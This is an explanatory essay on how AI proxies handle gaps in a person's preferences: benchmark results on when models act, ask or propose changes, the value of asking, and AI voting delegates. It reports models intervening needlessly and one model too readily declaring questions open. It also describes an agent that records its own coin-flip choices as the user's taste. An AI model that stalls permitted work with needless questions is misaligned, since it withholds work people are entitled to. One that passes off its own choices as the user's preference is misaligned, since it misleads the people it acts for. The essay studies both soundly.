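Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether newer models can tell which gaps in a person's requirements matter. Under their rule, a proxy should act if the same option is acceptable however the gap is filled. It should ask if every way of filling the gap has an acceptable option but no single option is acceptable in all of them. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

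In one of their examples, four people must choose one of four apartments, and they pick the one whose lowest ranking from any of them is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If one resident hasn't said whether Apartment 1 is better than Apartment 3, Apartment 1 wins either way, so the proxy should act. If the resident instead hasn't compared Apartments 1 and 2, and one of those must be their last choice, the winner is whichever of the two isn't last, so the proxy should ask. If no apartment is both cheap enough and close enough to work, more questions about taste won't help, and the proxy should suggest accepting a higher rent or a longer commute.

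The tasks came in pairs like this, with a similar gap in both tasks that mattered in only one. A model that always acted would get half the decisions right but never get both decisions in a pair right.

| Model | Decisions right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84% | 70% |

Li and colleagues examined two models most closely, and most of the mistakes by both were on tasks where the model should simply have acted (303 of Astra's 321 failures and 468 of Claude's 551). Gemini also intervened needlessly on 11 percent of the tasks where it should have acted, and failed to intervene on 6 percent of those where it should have. The earlier benchmark had mostly found the opposite fault. The newer models may explain the difference, but so may the prompts, which listed asking as a permitted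 response. Such an option had already made Claude Sonnet 4.5 too ready to declare a question open.

Having the model show its evidence, such as which option would be accepted under each way of filling the gap, was a practical remedy. Together with clearer instructions about the answer's format, it raised Astra's share of correct decisions from 93 to 98 percent on a subset of the tasks.

The benchmark is easier than real life in two ways. Each task with a missing preference hides only one comparison, and the person always has an answer. In a follow-up, Astra received the missing information after asking, and completed 99 percent of the tasks. Someone who is undecided might reply "I don't know", and the proxy would still have no preference to act on.

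### What a question is worth

Li and colleagues' rule also ignores how much is at stake, so a proxy would have to interrupt someone even over a trivial difference. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should ask only when the answer is worth more than the trouble of giving it.

Suppose Leila asks an AI agent to book a trip without saying whether she cares more about time or money. The table shows what each trip would be worth to her in euros, minus the fare. Regret is how much less the chosen trip is worth to her than the best one available.

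| | If time matters more | If money matters more | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast train | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Bus | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Slow train | 80 | 75 | 20 |

If the agent assigns equal probability to both cases, its best choice without asking is the slow train, worth 77.50 euros on average. If it asks first, it can book whichever of the fast train or the bus suits Leila, for an average of 95. Asking is worth the difference, 17.50, so the agent should ask unless Leila would pay more than that to avoid the interruption. If it already puts the probability that she cares about time at 90 percent, booking the fast train without asking is worth 94 on average, and asking first raises the average to 99. Asking is then worth only 5 euros, which may not justify calling her out of a meeting.

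This assumes that Leila knows the answer. If she doesn't but names one at random to be helpful, the agent will book the fast train or the bus based on her guess. That is worth 65 on average, 12.50 less than booking the slow train without asking. A question to someone who may be undecided should therefore include "no preference" as an answer.

Waiting can be better than asking when she is likely to know more soon. If there is an even chance that she will have decided by Friday, waiting is worthwhile as long as the fares rise by less than 8.75.

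An agent that can neither ask nor wait could pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the slow train. The slow train is never a bad choice, though it isn't the best in either case, and the agent needs no probabilities to find it. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (2020) describes how Lu and Boutilier applied the same idea to choosing a committee, picking the one with the smallest worst-case regret over all ways of completing the ballots.

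If the slow train is sold out, no compromise is left, and randomising may help. The agent can reduce the largest expected regret from 50 to about 29 by booking the fast train with probability 7 in 12 and the bus otherwise. But that figure is an average, and Leila is taking only one trip, so she may still end up with a regret of 50 or 70.

In a vote, the proxy can also abstain, but this isn't always neutral. If Dina's proxy abstains and Eli puts the park last, the park and the library tie with 5 points each. Any complete ballot from Dina would have broken the tie. Abstaining also discards the one preference she stated, for the park over the pool.

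### Delegates for citizens with no opinion

César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. Each citizen would have a software agent that could represent them on individual policies, so they wouldn't have to accept a party's whole programme. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict the choices such agents would need to make. The data came from a website where 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the candidates' programmes.

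They fine-tuned six models on half the volunteers, using a short description of each person (such as age, education and political leaning), and predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 7B did best, with 77 percent correct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came second with 70 percent. In most comparisons, the models, which are now old, predicted better than simply assuming that people always choose the policies of their own side's candidate.

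The scores don't account for undecided citizens. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the policy the person picked, whether that person cared deeply or guessed. The models' uncertainty was visible because some predictions changed when the two policies swapped places. Gudiño and colleagues rightly list this order effect as a problem to solve, but a delegate could also treat it as a reason to return the vote to the citizen.

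The volunteers may have been less settled than their choices suggest. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) describes the website and a French version of it. When the same pair came up again, people repeated their choice 89 percent of the time in Brazil and 79 percent in France. But only 74.6 percent of sets of three policies in Brazil were free of circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Coin flips would leave 75 percent of sets free of them, if each set counts once. One explanation is that people remembered their earlier choices without having a ranking behind them.

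Small biases matter when every delegate shares them. Before fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever policy came first. In an electorate of 10,000, 4,080 citizens might favour policy A, 4,420 might favour B and 1,500 might have no opinion. If A comes first and all the undecided citizens' delegates pick it, A wins by 5,580 to 4,420. If each of those delegates flips a coin instead, B almost certainly stays ahead, by about 340 votes.

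*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) presents an AI delegate as a way to spare citizens from evaluating large numbers of proposals. The delegate would predict their preferences on proposals they haven't looked at, which are the ones they are most likely to have no opinion on. The paper's experiment can't show how a delegate would handle a citizen with no opinion, because it checks every prediction against a choice that somebody made when asked.

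### Reporting a preference or creating one

There is a good case for letting a proxy decide even when the person it acts for is undecided. Many decisions can't wait, and refusing to choose then means accepting whatever happens by default. People also delegate because they don't want to think about something, and a proxy that keeps asking makes them think about it anyway. Elected representatives regularly vote on matters about which most of their voters have no opinion, and people generally don't expect them to abstain.

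An elected representative openly uses their own judgment and has to answer for it at the next election, whereas a digital delegate's vote counts as the citizen's own preference. If the citizen had no preference, the delegate has created one and attributed it to them.

An agent can make an undecided person look decided without changing her mind. Suppose Leila hasn't decided between the fast train and the bus, so her agent flips a coin, books the train and stores the booking as evidence of her taste. Next time, her history contains one fast train and no buses, so the agent books the train again. After ten trips, that one coin flip has made her look like someone with a firm preference for fast trains. The agent could avoid this by recording which choices she made and which it made for her.

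A proxy might also change what people think, though there is little direct evidence of this. Holter and colleagues, who built a tool that turns vague descriptions such as "original" into measurable criteria, point out that people may discover what they mean only after seeing how a system applies their words. They also warn that too much guidance can steer people. The nearest experimental evidence comes from YouGov's poll on the Public Affairs Act, where party labels shifted people's opinions about a law that didn't exist. Hearing that "your delegate voted for zoning reform" might similarly influence someone who had never thought about zoning.

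Researchers could test this by recruiting people who say they are undecided about a policy and having each person's delegate vote for or against it at random in a mock referendum. They would tell people how their delegates had voted, then ask for their own opinions a month later. If people whose delegates had voted in favour were more supportive of the policy, the delegates would have shaped the opinions they were supposed to represent.

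The case for letting an agent decide is much stronger for purchases than for votes. If Leila's agent books the wrong train, she has one bad afternoon and can tell it what to do differently next time. But delegates who vote on behalf of thousands of undecided citizens can impose a policy on everyone else and make it look as though the public had asked for it. A shopping agent can reasonably choose and say that it did, but a voting delegate should hand the ballot back or leave it blank.
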